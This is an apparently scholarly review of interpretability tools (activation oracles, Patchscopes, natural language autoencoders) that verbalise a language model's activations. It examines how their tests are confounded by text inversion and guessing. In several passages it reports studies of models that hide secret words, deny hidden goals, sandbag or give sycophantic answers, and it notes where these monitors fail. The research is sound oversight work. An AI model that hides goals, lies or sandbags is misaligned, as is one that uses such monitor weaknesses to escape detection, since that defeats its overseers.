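Li and colleagues created PersonaQA as a test that an observer cannot solve from the input text alone. It consists of 72 invented people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They had other language models write 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, and fine-tuned the source network on these texts. In the test, the source network processes only a sentence such as "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and the observer has to give one of the six attributes.

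The dataset has three versions. In the plain version, the attributes fit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. The shuffled version reassigns the attributes at random, which makes him a skier from France. In the fantasy version, names and attributes are made up. Gravos Brixuna, for instance, comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball. The table gives the average accuracy over the six attributes with Llama.

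| Version | Text only | LatentQA observer | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Shuffled | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A text-only baseline can make an observer seem to read the network when it doesn't, as the plain version shows. With Ministral, the LatentQA observer named the right country every time, while the model with only the text did so 3% of the time. But the text-only model mostly refused to answer or ran past the 20-token limit, so its score is a poor measure of how much the name reveals about the country. On the shuffled version, where the name doesn't indicate the country, the observer's accuracy fell to 1%.

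Li and colleagues also gave the observer activations from the Llama network that had learned the shuffled facts and compared its answers with the original, unshuffled facts. The observer named the original country 94% of the time and the country that the source network had learned 3% of the time.

They take this as a sign that the observer relies on its own knowledge. But the source network began with the same pretrained weights, so it may still associate the name Mohammad Aziz with Pakistan, and its activations may carry that association. The result shows that the observer missed the newly learned facts and reported an older stereotype, but it doesn't show which network's weights the stereotype came from.

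Patchscopes got 24% of the shuffled sports and 27% of the shuffled board games right, significantly more than the text-only model. Li and colleagues suspected lucky guesses, because few sports and games are common and Patchscopes gets one attempt per layer. They gave the text-only model the same number of attempts, and it got 19% of each right.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* found a similar tendency in a verbaliser that had to detect which word a fine-tuned model was hiding. With Qwen2.5-7B, the verbaliser mentioned "book" in 40% of its descriptions of models that were hiding a different word, so a correct answer of "book" is weak evidence that it detected the hidden word.

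The fantasy version makes lucky guesses practically impossible, and both observers scored zero. The source network had learned many of the facts. When Li and colleagues prompted it directly, its accuracy ranged from 50% for board games to 92% for music genres. But a score of zero may understate what the observers detected. An observer might detect what kind of sport someone plays but be unable to name it, because it had never encountered a word like "Zephyrball".

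### Observers that know more than the source network

To remove this handicap, Li and colleagues taught the observer the invented vocabulary. They made a larger fantasy set of 200 people, with at most ten possible values per attribute, and trained the source network on all 200 but the observer on only 160. On the remaining 40, the LatentQA observer now averaged 0.24 and Patchscopes 0.35. Some of this must be guesswork, since a random guess among ten values is right a tenth of the time.

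The reverse experiment is the paper's clearest evidence that observers answer from their own knowledge. The source network was an ordinary Llama model that had not been trained on facts about the people named in the input, while the observer had. The LatentQA observer averaged 0.27 and Patchscopes 0.37, slightly higher than when the source network had been trained on the facts. The source network's activations could provide the names but none of the attributes, so any accuracy above guessing came from the observers' own training.

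A further test with Patchscopes varied which networks had learned the shuffled facts. The observer's accuracy was at most 3% when it had not learned them, whether or not the source network had. Accuracy reached 35% when both networks had learned them.

The wording of the question can also determine the answer. Li and colleagues gave an observer activations from a text about a New Zealand coin and told it that the official currency must be the shekel, and its answer agreed. When they only suggested the forint and said they weren't sure, it gave the correct answer, the New Zealand dollar. Even neutral rewordings lowered the LatentQA observer's accuracy by about four points on average.

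### Whether the activations contained the facts

The low PersonaQA scores may reflect information missing from the activations rather than a failure of the observer. A network that processes "My name is Gravos Brixuna" does not yet need his favourite board game, and may retrieve it only when someone asks. In that case, the fact is in the network's weights but not in the activations that the observer received, so the observer cannot read it.

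Results from linear probes partly support this. Li and colleagues trained probes on activations for 160 of the 200 fantasy people and tested them on the other 40. The probes averaged 25% accuracy, about the same as the LatentQA observer. This low accuracy is only partly because the source network learned the facts imperfectly. When prompted directly, the network gave the right country 20% of the time, so the probe's 18% accuracy on countries is about as high as one could expect. But the network gave the right sport 97% of the time, and the probe for sports reached only 25%.

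The probe results were weak evidence that the activations lacked the information, though. The probes were trained on about 16 examples for each possible value, using activations with 4,096 entries from only one layer and token position. A probe with more examples or a better position might have found much more.

The objection therefore weakens the conclusion that verbalisers overlook facts that are plainly in the activations. It does not explain why an observer answers Pakistan when the source network has learned that the answer is France, or why it describes people the source network has no information about. If the activations contained no answer, the observer should have reported that instead of giving one.

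PersonaQA also doesn't quite meet the strict definition of privileged information, because researchers can get the facts by prompting the source network. It tests the more basic ability to report what that network has learned.

Karvonen and colleagues responded to the criticism by testing their activation oracles on PersonaQA. The original dataset was not public, so they built a shuffled version with advice from the original's creators. It has 100 people and 500 training texts per person. They preferred this version because its attributes are ordinary words that an observer already knows. As in the Taboo test, the oracles had trained only on activations from the original models.

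For open questions such as "What is this person's favorite food?", accuracy on the open-weight models rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with the full training mixture. Accuracy on Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that the oracles extract some information that exists only in the source network's weights, not in the input.

This is plausible, but the margin on the open-weight models is small. Often only three to five of the 100 people share a given attribute, so repeating one common answer would be right about 3 to 5% of the time, or more if some answers are especially common. Running the same oracles on the original networks, which never learned the biographies, would directly measure how often guesses are right. The varied training data also cannot explain the higher score on Claude, because every training mixture did about equally well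 there. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that Claude may have learned the facts differently or that differences in how they trained its oracle contributed.

They could not train a probe for comparison because each attribute had too few examples. Instead, they cite the 25% that probes reached on Li and colleagues' related dataset, which suggests that even a good reader might score far below 100%.

Karvonen and colleagues also found that the source networks' new knowledge was brittle. The networks answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly, but only about 55% of yes/no questions, where guessing gives 50%. They infer that the activations may not represent the facts robustly. However, the oracles for Llama and Qwen did better on yes/no questions than the fine-tuned networks themselves, so the activations may have contained some facts that the networks failed to use in this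 format.

### Taking the activation away

Training can change an observer's answers even when it is given no activation, and a text-only baseline misses this because it uses an ordinary model. A second control therefore gives the trained observer the question without the activation.

Researchers ran this control in 2026 on questions that Chinese language models avoid. Qwen3-32B encodes facts about the persecution of Falun Gong, the events at Tiananmen Square in 1989 and the detention camps in Xinjiang, but it responds to questions about them with refusals or false answers. An activation oracle appeared to extract these facts from the model's activations, but it answered as well, and sometimes better, without any activations. An ordinary copy of Qwen given only the conversation did about as well on most prompts.

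The oracle started as a copy of Qwen, so its weights already contained the censored facts, and its training seems to have loosened the restrictions on discussing them. The test covered only three prompts, but it is enough to show that these answers are not evidence of information the source network contained but did not output.

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) reports more detailed controls. Its observer is a language model with an adapter, a small network that converts an activation into vectors the model can process like words. Without the adapter's output, the fine-tuned model still did much better on classification questions than the untrained one, evidently because it had learned the format and which answers were likely. It remained much weaker on summaries and questions about specific facts, where only the full observer, given the right activation, did well. An adapter with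 random weights did not help the untrained model at all.

These controls rule out answers that the observer can give from the question alone, but they don't rule out text inversion. The questions in this study are about the input text, and the observer's training begins with reconstructing that text.

The finding can be stated as a comparison. If $A$ is an observer's accuracy with the inputs in brackets, its score is evidence that it read the source network only to the extent that

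$$A(\text{question, activation}) > \max\big\{A(\text{question}),\ A(\text{question, text})\big\}.$$

An advantage over the baselines is informative only if they are equally good at giving answers in the required form. Ministral's result on countries, 100% against 3%, is a reason for caution about this.

### A copy of the source network or a different model

Much of this trouble comes from using a copy of the source network as the observer. A different model would share less of the source network's knowledge, but it would have to learn what that network's activations mean.

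In their first attempts, Li and colleagues trained Ministral on the LatentQA questions with activations from Llama. It averaged 0.08 on the six kinds of factual question, compared with 0.64 for a Llama observer. Given activations from a text that mentioned the Balearic Islands and paella, it named Japan as the dish's country of origin. It did much better on questions about the tone an assistant would adopt, which were like those in its training data. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have been inadequate. They add that, more generally, researchers have no obvious way to decide which observer to believe when two describe the same activation differently.

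Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, compared observers more systematically. Their "privileged access" hypothesis is that a model can learn to explain its own internals better than another model can. They trained the observers to describe sparse autoencoder features from the source network, Llama-3.1-8B, then tested them on new features and on whole activations. For features, a language model judged how closely each description matched a reference. For whole activations, the score was the correlation between the activity the description predicted and the real activity. Both scores are out of 100.

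| Observer | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (same model) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B (previous version) | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random starting projection | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pretrained projection | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The copy read whole activations clearly better than Qwen or the much larger Llama, both of which did worse than looking up the most similar feature in the training set and repeating its description. But the previous version of Llama, a different model with very similar activations, did as well as the copy. The larger Llama also improved a great deal when Li, Guo and colleagues first trained its projection to match its own activations. The projection is the matrix that converts the source network's activations into vectors of the right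 size. The copy's advantage therefore seems to come mainly from having activations similar to the source network's, and a different model can gain part of it through training.

A copy also learns faster. With 0.8% of the training features, it reached 89% of its final score on whole activations, while Qwen reached 46% of its own final score, which was lower than the copy's.

In another experiment, the researchers added a hint to a multiple-choice question, and the observer had to predict from text alone, without any activations, how the source network's answer would change if the hint were removed. With Qwen3-8B as the source network, a trained copy of Qwen predicted the exact outcome 83.4% of the time, and a trained Llama 58.1%. The copy presumably does better because it would answer the question much as the source network does. This similarity helps it predict behaviour, but also makes a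 copy's answers about activations in other tasks hard to interpret.

Earlier, in *Meta-Models*, Costarelli, Allen and Field (2024) used phi-2, a small Microsoft model, to answer yes/no questions about activations from Llama-3.1-8B. They balanced the data so that "yes" was correct half the time for every question, which prevents an observer from scoring well by learning each question's usual answer. After training only on the sentiment of film reviews, phi-2 was about 75% accurate at detecting whether Llama was lying. When they added emotion and language identification to the training, accuracy fell to about 50%.

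The balanced questions do not rule out text inversion. Costarelli and colleagues put the correct answer to each question in Llama's prompt, so an observer that recovered enough of the text might recognise a lie by comparing Llama's answer with the correct one. The results are also averages of only two runs, and they varied considerably with the training data.

Newer observers that read a different model's activations answer questions about the input nearly as well as observers that read their own model's. In *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, Qwen3-4B read activations from Llama, Gemma and Yi models. With Llama-3.1-8B as the source network, its answers scored 0.369 for similarity in meaning to the reference answers, compared with 0.379 for a Llama observer trained in the same way and 0.362 for an activation oracle. Li and colleagues' Ministral observer therefore probably failed because of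 how it was trained. Larger Qwen observers generally did better, with scores rising from 0.323 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.388 at 14 billion. They may read the activations more accurately, or they may be better at filling in missing information.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, use text inversion as their explanation method. One model reconstructs the input text from a single activation, without access to the question. A separate model then answers the question from the reconstruction alone, so a researcher can check which details the answer relies on. They first train the inversion model to reproduce texts. They then sample eight reconstructions of each text and train the inversion model to favor those that preserve more of the content, including names and numbers.

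With Llama-3.1-8B as the source network, the best observer that answers questions directly from the activation scored 0.492 out of 1. The two-step method scored 0.608 with Llama as the inversion model and 0.624 with the smaller Qwen3-4B. These gains call for some caution because the model that judged the final answers also supplied the training scores, so the inversion model may have learned to produce text that leads to high scores from that particular judge. In 37% of Qwen's reconstructions, at least half of the four-word sequences were repetitions. The inversion model can also invent details, although Zhao and colleagues found that it made up patients' names far less often than observers trained on questions.

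An observer therefore does not have to be a copy of the source network to recover what was in that network's input text. These studies don't show whether a different model can also report knowledge stored in the source network, because the answers to their questions are in the input text.

Fine-tuning the source network after the observer's training, as in the Taboo and PersonaQA tests, keeps the activations similar but gives the source network knowledge the observer lacks. This only works for facts researchers can plant. An observer copied from the source network will always share what that network learned in its original training. To test that knowledge, Li and colleagues suggest collecting questions that the source network and a different model answer differently when given the same text. If the second model switches to the source network's answer when it receives that network's activations,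 it has probably read the answer from them.

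## Tests that keep the text fixed and change the network's internal state

A text-only baseline compares an observer with another model that doesn't receive the activations. Researchers can also give the observer two activations that come from the same tokens but different internal states, and ask the same question about both. An observer that works by text inversion recovers the same text both times, so it should give the same answer. If the two states differ in the property the question is about, an observer that reads them must answer differently.

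Researchers had earlier objected to saliency maps that look the same after a network's weights are randomised. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies that objection to verbalisers. A description can be highly plausible and still unfaithful, so a reader's impression cannot replace a test that changes the network and checks whether the description changes with it.

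A language model's activation at a given position depends only on its weights and the text up to that position, so the same text in the same network always gives the same activation. To produce two different states from the same text, researchers have to change something else, and their choice determines what a change in the observer's answer can show.

| What researchers change | What stays the same | What a changed answer may still reflect |
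|---|---|---|
| Earlier text | The tokens at the positions the observer reads | Earlier words that attention carried forward |
| The source network's weights | The whole text | Any trace of the fine-tuning, used by the network or not |
| The activation, by adding a vector | The text, if the vector is weak enough | The added vector itself |

### Identical tokens after different text

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) tests the public activation oracles for Qwen3 on safety-related tasks. Most of its experiments use Qwen3-32B as the source network and take activations from halfway through its layers.

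One test used 25 pairs of problems. In each pair, one version was complete, such as a question about a swimming pool 25 metres long and 10 metres wide, and the other left something out, for example by giving only the pool's floor area. From Qwen's reasoning about both versions, the test took 54 neutral stretches of text, such as "That means we only need to", that occur naturally in either case. The oracle received activations from these tokens and had to determine whether the problem lacked information.

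The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of the 54 pairs and never correctly identified what was missing. It also reported missing information for 59% of the complete problems. It gave both answers, so the agreement within pairs didn't come from always saying "No". Its answer evidently depended on the tokens and hardly at all on the problem that came before.

However, nobody checked whether the activations differed in the relevant respect. Qwen may not have detected that the pool's dimensions were missing, and Bauer and colleagues, who later adapted the test, describe it as using questions on which the model fails to detect the missing information. If so, an oracle that accurately reported Qwen's state would give the same answer in both cases. The oracle could distinguish them only by recovering the earlier problem and finding the omission itself, which is text inversion. A probe trained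 on the same activations could have shown whether they differed in this respect.

In the arithmetic test, Jakkli and colleagues gave Qwen calculations to answer without written reasoning and asked the oracle for the result before Qwen had produced any of it. The oracle named "10" and "12" for every problem, even when the true answer was −8369 or 138. It did so whether it received activations from the whole prompt or only from the chat-template tokens before the reply. The whole prompt contains the calculation, so an oracle that recovered it could have tried to work out the answer itself, but this did not happen either. The researchers note that the right number may still have ranked high among the oracle's candidate answers, masked by a constant bias, but they did not check this.

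### Reasoning that hides its cause

In the sycophancy test, the texts differ because only some prompts hint at the user's preference. The researchers used moral dilemmas on which such a hint reliably changes Qwen's answer from A to B, but Qwen's reasoning justifies B without mentioning the user. They compared ten prompts with a hint and ten without, and asked the oracle questions such as "Is this answer influenced by the user?"

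With activations from Qwen's full reply, the oracle told the two groups apart with an AUROC of 0.60. It reached 0.55 when predicting whether Qwen would choose A or B from the tokens just before the reply. A probe on the same activations reached 0.77 at detecting the hint's influence.

These figures are imprecise. If each of the 20 prompts counts once, the standard error of an AUROC near chance is about 0.13, so 0.60 is compatible with guessing and not clearly worse than 0.77. Jakkli and colleagues also scored the probe on its own training data, which they say probably inflates the result. The probe could also separate the groups by detecting which answer the reasoning supports, rather than the user's influence, because Qwen answered A without the hint and B with it.

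### Why a model changes course

Reasoning models often write "Wait" partway through a problem and try another approach, which researchers call backtracking. Jakkli and colleagues generated 2,000 pieces of reasoning on arithmetic problems and selected places where the model backtracked but the text just before did not make the reason obvious. In one case, the oracle received activations from only "-4006." and had to explain why Qwen was about to backtrack.

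About 10% of the oracle's answers were correct and specific. The researchers then discarded cases where a language model could give the right answer from the preceding text alone, which left about 5%, or roughly 100 of 2,300 turning points. In a comparison on 181 questions, a language model answered none correctly when it received only the tokens under the activations, and 51 when it also received the user's prompt.

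In the remaining 5% of cases, the oracle may have read Qwen's reasons from the activations. To test this, the researchers took turning points that the oracle had explained correctly and planted a different mistake earlier in the reasoning. The tokens at the reading position stayed the same, but the reason for backtracking changed. Many edits were unusable because Qwen no longer backtracked or backtracked for an unrelated reason.

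The oracle was tested on 15 edited pieces of reasoning. Whenever it updated its answer correctly, the new answer repeated a keyword from just before the reading position. In one problem, Qwen checks that 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity, and the edited version checks the last digit instead. The oracle received activations from the tokens ". Wait," in both versions and correctly changed its answer from algebraic identities to digits, but the words "units digit" came immediately before those tokens in the edited version.

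The oracle's answers depend on more than the tokens whose activations it receives. But attention had carried nearby words into those activations, so the oracle could have produced every correct answer by repeating them. When researchers change the earlier text, the oracle's failures are evidence against it if the activations contained the information it needed, but its successes may still come from text inversion.

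### Vague answers and some successes

Such a test cannot score an answer that fits both states, and the oracles gave many answers of this kind. Jakkli and colleagues asked 77 questions about 33 pieces of reasoning in subjects such as geometry, physics and logic. A language model judged 49.4% of the answers to be vague or generic. More specific answers were often wrong in a recognisable way. For a problem about arranging plates in a circle, the oracle mentioned arrangements, which was relevant, but also the letters of "BANANA", which were not in the problem.

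The oracle did better in settings closer to its training. When it could choose among four possible reasons for backtracking, it was right on 66% of 15 questions, compared with 47% for a language model that received only the same tokens as text, a difference of three questions. Predictions of neighbouring tokens were scored by F1, which combines the share of predicted tokens that are right with the share of the right tokens that were predicted. The oracle scored 38% on following tokens and 45% on preceding ones, against 29.8% and 19.5% for the text-only model. The larger gain was on preceding tokens, which is direct evidence that the oracle can recover text.

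The most interesting success used steering, in which researchers add a vector to a model's activations to push its output towards a concept. Jakkli and colleagues steered Qwen with a vector for pirates at increasing strength. At a strength of 0.15, the output was almost the same as without steering. A language model reading the output did not detect the change, but the oracle did. At 0.5, the text was fully pirate-themed, and at 1.0, Qwen produced only strings of the digit 4.

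The observer is unlikely to have produced this result by recovering the output text, because the text had hardly changed. However, the result comes from a single concept, which the researchers added to the activations as one clean direction. A state that a model reaches through its own reasoning may be much harder to read.

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of the study, reports that the oracles score at or near chance on the missing-information, arithmetic and sycophancy tests. It considers this a substantial weakness in the released oracles as general safety tools, but a fixable one. It also recommends that every future evaluation include the no-activation control and tasks on which text inversion cannot help.

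### Questions an oracle could answer

A hard test is useful only if an ideal oracle could pass it. Bauer and colleagues give two principles for constructing training data and recommend them for evaluations too. Solvability means that the activations must plausibly contain the answer, and targetedness means that the oracle must not be able to get the answer by recovering the text. The missing-information test is strong on targetedness, but its solvability is uncertain.

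Their benchmark, AObench, has eleven tasks, several of them taken from Jakkli and colleagues, including missing information, sycophancy, arithmetic and backtracking. The task most relevant to this section, "Not Just Reading Tokens", gives the oracle activations from identical tokens that follow different earlier contexts and checks whether its answers differ meaningfully. Bauer and colleagues call this a relatively clean test and report a significant improvement on it. But it has the same limitation as the edited reasoning, because an oracle that recovers the earlier context from the activations would also pass.

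In another task, the oracle must predict what answer the source network would give to an exam question if its reasoning were interrupted. Researchers can find out by interrupting the network. But the oracle is a copy of the network, so if it recovers the question and answers it itself, it will often give the same answer.

The training recipe changes that raised the overall score also affected the two faults Jakkli and colleagues described. The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, where 0 is chance. The score for avoiding hallucinations, averaged over four tasks, rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. The second figure excludes an initial increase in hallucinations, which Bauer and colleagues attribute to the new training questions, since an oracle that makes more specific claims has more opportunities to be wrong. They also found that the hallucination rate fell roughly linearly as the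 oracle received activations from more positions.

Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal and the gains in usability substantial. Even the improved oracles score far closer to chance than to perfect on specificity. Language models judge many of the answers, which adds noise.

They also dispute the sycophancy result, because Qwen-based oracles habitually answer "No", which can hide a good signal in the probabilities. This objection is sound for accuracy, but Jakkli and colleagues also reported an AUROC of 0.60. The habit would lower that figure only if they calculated it from the answers instead of the probabilities. The AUROC of 0.83 that Bauer and colleagues found also does not show where the signal came from.

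A further baseline would address that. Bauer and colleagues trained a model with the oracle's objective but gave it the full text up to the relevant position instead of activations. Because this model is a copy of the source network, it computes much the same activations from the text. They ran the comparison once, early in the project, and found similar performance, but they are too unsure of the result to offer it as strong evidence. They write that if the result holds up, oracles would still help to establish what a particular activation contains or to audit a different model, but would be no better for monitoring than a model trained on the text.

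The same-text idea can also serve as a training signal. In one experiment, Bauer and colleagues rewarded the oracle partly for changing its answer when the activations came from a clearly different context. Scores went up on some tasks and down on others. The main obstacle was finding a language model that could reliably distinguish good answers from bad ones. Rewarding a changed answer also does not by itself make the new answer correct.

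### The same text in networks with different weights

To rule out text inversion entirely, researchers need to keep the whole text fixed, which they can do by running it through several source networks that differ only in their fine-tuning. Taboo models suit this purpose because each is fine-tuned to hide a different word, so the right answer changes from network to network.

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, made this comparison with versions of Qwen3-8B that hid the words "book", "flag", "leaf", "moon" and "wave". Cooperative versions gave hints without saying the word, while strict versions had also learned to refuse requests for it. In the same-text condition, the user's message was always "Give me a hint about your secret word." The researchers supplied a neutral reply, such as "Okay, got it.", instead of letting the model write one, and recorded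 the activations at the reply's tokens. An oracle then had to name the secret word.

As a control, they also recorded activations while the models answered unrelated questions, such as "What is 15 times 27?" If an oracle often named the right word from these activations, it might simply favour that word.

The table gives the percentage of exactly right answers for cooperative networks trained only on Taboo conversations. The general oracle had trained on activations from the original Qwen. The other oracles had trained on activations from a Taboo network that hid either the same word as the network under test or a different one. The different-word figures are averages over four oracles.

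| Secret word | Same text: general oracle | Same text: oracle trained on a different word | Same text: oracle trained on this word | Off-topic text: all oracles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| book | 98 | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| flag | 63 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| leaf | 34 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| moon | 85 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| wave | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The general oracle gave five different answers to the same text, and each was right far more often than guessing would allow. Neither text inversion nor a favourite word can produce this pattern, so the information must have come from the differences between the networks. This is stronger evidence than any from the tests with edited reasoning, and the oracle had never trained on a Taboo network.

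The success was limited to cooperative networks. With strict ones, the general oracle named the word in at most 13% of the same-text cases, and usually in none. A linear probe identified the hidden word from the same-text activations every time, for both kinds of network. But the probe had trained on activations from the same fine-tuned networks, so, as Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge, it could learn to recognise each network by any trace of its training and attach the right label. They also found that probes trained on one kind of network often worked on another that hid the same word. Recognising an individual network cannot explain that, although networks with the same word also shared much of their training data.

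The zeros in the off-topic column show that the oracles do not name these five words by habit. A high score there could have come from a trace of the fine-tuning, not only from the bias or fabrication that Bersia and Gaintseva say it would indicate. Their probes identified the hidden word from off-topic activations more than 98% of the time, so some trace evidently remains during arithmetic. An oracle that named "moon" for the moon network and "leaf" for the leaf network while both were multiplying numbers would be reading that trace. Researchers have to compare an oracle's answers across networks to distinguish this from bias.

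### An oracle that stops naming one word

Bersia and Gaintseva found that training an oracle on a particular Taboo network made it worse at naming that network's secret, though they had expected it to specialize in reading that network. When cooperative networks gave hints, the general oracle named the word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a network with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a network with the same secret.

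In the same-text condition, oracles trained on other words failed almost as badly, so training on any Taboo network seems to damage this ability. When half of the networks' fine-tuning data was ordinary conversation, the failure was more specific to the oracle's own word. For "moon", the same-text scores in that case were 94% for the general oracle, 61% for oracles trained on other words and 26% for those trained on "moon". For "leaf", they were 76%, 31% and 1%.

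A network that hides both "leaf" and "moon" allows a cleaner comparison, because the text, weights and activations are the same and only the oracle changes. The table gives the average probability each oracle assigned to the two words while the network gave hints.

| Oracle | Probability of "leaf" | Probability of "moon" |
|---|---|---|
| General | 0.060 | 0.320 |
| Trained on a "leaf" network | 0.011 | 0.239 |
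| Trained on a "moon" network | 0.069 | 0.143 |

Each specialised oracle lost most of its ability on its own word. This loss therefore comes from how the oracle learned to report, not from what the source network represents.

Probes on the oracle's internal vectors support this. In the same-text condition, the probes identified the hidden word with 99 to 100% accuracy at every layer tested, even in oracles that almost never named it, so the information had entered the oracle but did not reach its answer. When the researchers removed the oracle's learned adjustments from layers 18 to 23, the probability of the right word rose by a factor of 1.5 to 3 in tests with hints.

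A likely reason is that the secret was present in every activation during the oracle's training but never helped answer a training question, so the oracle could learn to ignore it. The experiments do not test this explanation directly, and they cover only one base model and five words. They do show that the oracle can be confident even when it misses the secret. In a same-text test with "moon", the oracle trained on that word gave a probability of 0.85 to its top answer and almost none to "moon".

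For an audit, this favours training the oracle on a version of the network from before it acquired the trait researchers are looking for. Such a version may not exist if the trait developed during the original training.

### Counting secrets that a network does not have

Taboo networks can also be used to test observers that receive no question. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, used verbalisers that write a free-form description of each activation. They took four base models and three Taboo versions of each, with "moon", "ship" or "snow" as the hidden word. The verbalisers had been trained only on the base models.

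Four prompts asked for the secret without containing any of the three secret words. Where the text was identical across a base model's three versions, the description contained the network's own secret at 12 to 25% of positions and another version's secret at no more than 2.8%. For example, at the same token of the same question, the descriptions for Gemma-3-12B mentioned a celestial body for the moon network, a boat for the ship network and weather vocabulary for the snow network.

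Torrielli and colleagues conclude that text inversion cannot explain these results, and the design supports them. The second figure is as important as the first. A rate of 12 to 25% would mean little if the verbaliser mentioned moons just as often when the network was hiding "ship". Researchers can express the useful part of the score as a difference:

$$P(\text{names } w \mid \text{network hides } w) - P(\text{names } w \mid \text{network hides another word}).$$

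The first term is the hit rate and the second is the false-positive rate. Running the verbaliser without an activation can reveal some of the words it overuses. But it may overuse others only when it receives an activation, so researchers have to measure false positives on real activations from other networks.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* measured the hit rate and the false-positive rate for 20 secret words. Its verbalisers described the difference between a fine-tuned network's activation and the original network's activation on the same neutral prompt. For most words, the hit rate was considerably higher than the false-positive rate. The exceptions were "song" and especially "book", which had a false-positive rate of 40% for Qwen2.5-7B.

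A short calculation shows how little "book" then tells an auditor. Suppose that all 20 words are equally likely, and that the verbaliser mentions "book" every time a network really hides it. For a description that mentions "book", the probability that this is the secret is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 1}{0.05 \times 1 + 0.95 \times 0.40} \approx 0.12.$$

The false-positive count also helps to interpret the results of further training. The researchers rewarded the verbaliser for naming the secrets of six networks and tested it on networks with other secrets. With Qwen, the share of descriptions that named the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%. A verbaliser that had only learned to mention more concrete nouns would name both right and wrong words more often. The rates for wrong secrets mostly stayed below 2%, so the improvement reflects better reading. At these rates, the same calculation gives a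 probability of about 0.49 from one description, and agreement across several positions could raise it. With Gemma-3-12B, the gain was small, from 5.9% to 10.0%.

Some of the best results came from positions before the user's message, where the text is only the chat template and a fixed system prompt. The user's prompt cannot influence activations there, so the comparison between networks is very clean. However, all 20 prompts yield exactly the same activation in a given network, so they amount to only one test of that network. Sampling more descriptions from that activation shows how consistent the verbaliser is, but does not add another test.

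Yes-or-no questions need the same control, as the 59% false alarm rate on complete problems showed. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested whether an oracle could detect lies from eight networks that had hidden goals and denied them. The study set a separate threshold for each network so that the oracle wrongly flagged 2% of honest cases. At these thresholds, the oracle caught between 13% and 99% of the lies from seven of the networks, but only 18 of 282 (6%) from the eighth, "math-sandbagger". An average over all eight would have hidden this failure. Researchers need examples they already know to be honest to set these thresholds, and they may not have any when auditing an unfamiliar network.

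## Observers trained to describe an activation well enough to rebuild it

Researchers need known answers to test an observer, and also to train a supervised one. Karvonen and colleagues, for example, had to take the answers for their activation oracles from the texts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that this restricts training to the narrow range of cases where researchers can get an answer. The observer has to generalise to everything else, including most of what an auditor wants to know.

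Sparse autoencoders learn without labels, by rebuilding the activation from a list of weighted directions, but someone still has to work out what each direction means. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) also learns by rebuilding the activation, but from English text instead of a list. One language model, the verbaliser, describes the activation, and another, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the activation from the description alone. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have carried information about the activation.

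Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published the method in May 2026. They credit Chalnev with independently developing a closely related method, Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles, which also trains a verbaliser and a reconstructor together. According to *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the main difference in starting point is that Chalnev's verbaliser first learns from LatentQA-style questions and neighbouring tokens, while Anthropic's first learns from written summaries.

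### From a vector to English and back

The verbaliser is a full copy of the source network. Its fixed prompt asks for a description of a vector and contains one special token as a placeholder for it. Researchers scale the activation to a fixed length and substitute it for that token's vector. The length matters a good deal. For open models, the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the same layer works reasonably well, and this is much longer than an ordinary word vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that a long vector passes through the verbaliser's early layers with little change and reaches the layers whose weights can process it. The verbaliser then writes four or five short passages.

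The reconstructor is a copy of the source network that ends at the layer the activation came from. It processes the description inside another fixed prompt. A learned linear map with a shift then converts the reconstructor's activation at the last token into the reconstruction.

Both models train to minimise the same error. If $h$ is the activation, scaled to length 1, $z$ the description and $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ the vector rebuilt from it, the loss is

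$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2\big],$$

the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt vector. The fraction of variance explained compares this with the error of always guessing the mean activation $\bar h$:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\big[\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2\big]}.$$

If guessing the mean gives an average squared error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's is 0.15, the FVE is $1 - 0.15/0.50 = 0.70$. The formula only compares vectors, so a description can score well without being readable or true.

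### The warm start

Without further training, a copy of the source network writes nonsense when given a middle-layer activation in place of a word vector, because it has never received such an input. In some early runs that skipped supervised training, the FVE rose while the descriptions became garbled. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with supervised training. They cut off ordinary texts at random points, record the activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each text. The verbaliser learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

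In its summary, Claude has to name the four or five features most useful to a language model for predicting what comes next, and to focus on what the model must be "thinking about". For example, one text about sixteenth-century Korea breaks off in the middle of a name, at "the Annals of the Jos". Claude's summary mentions the pattern of court intrigue and the formal style, and ends by noting that the name "Joseon" has to be completed.

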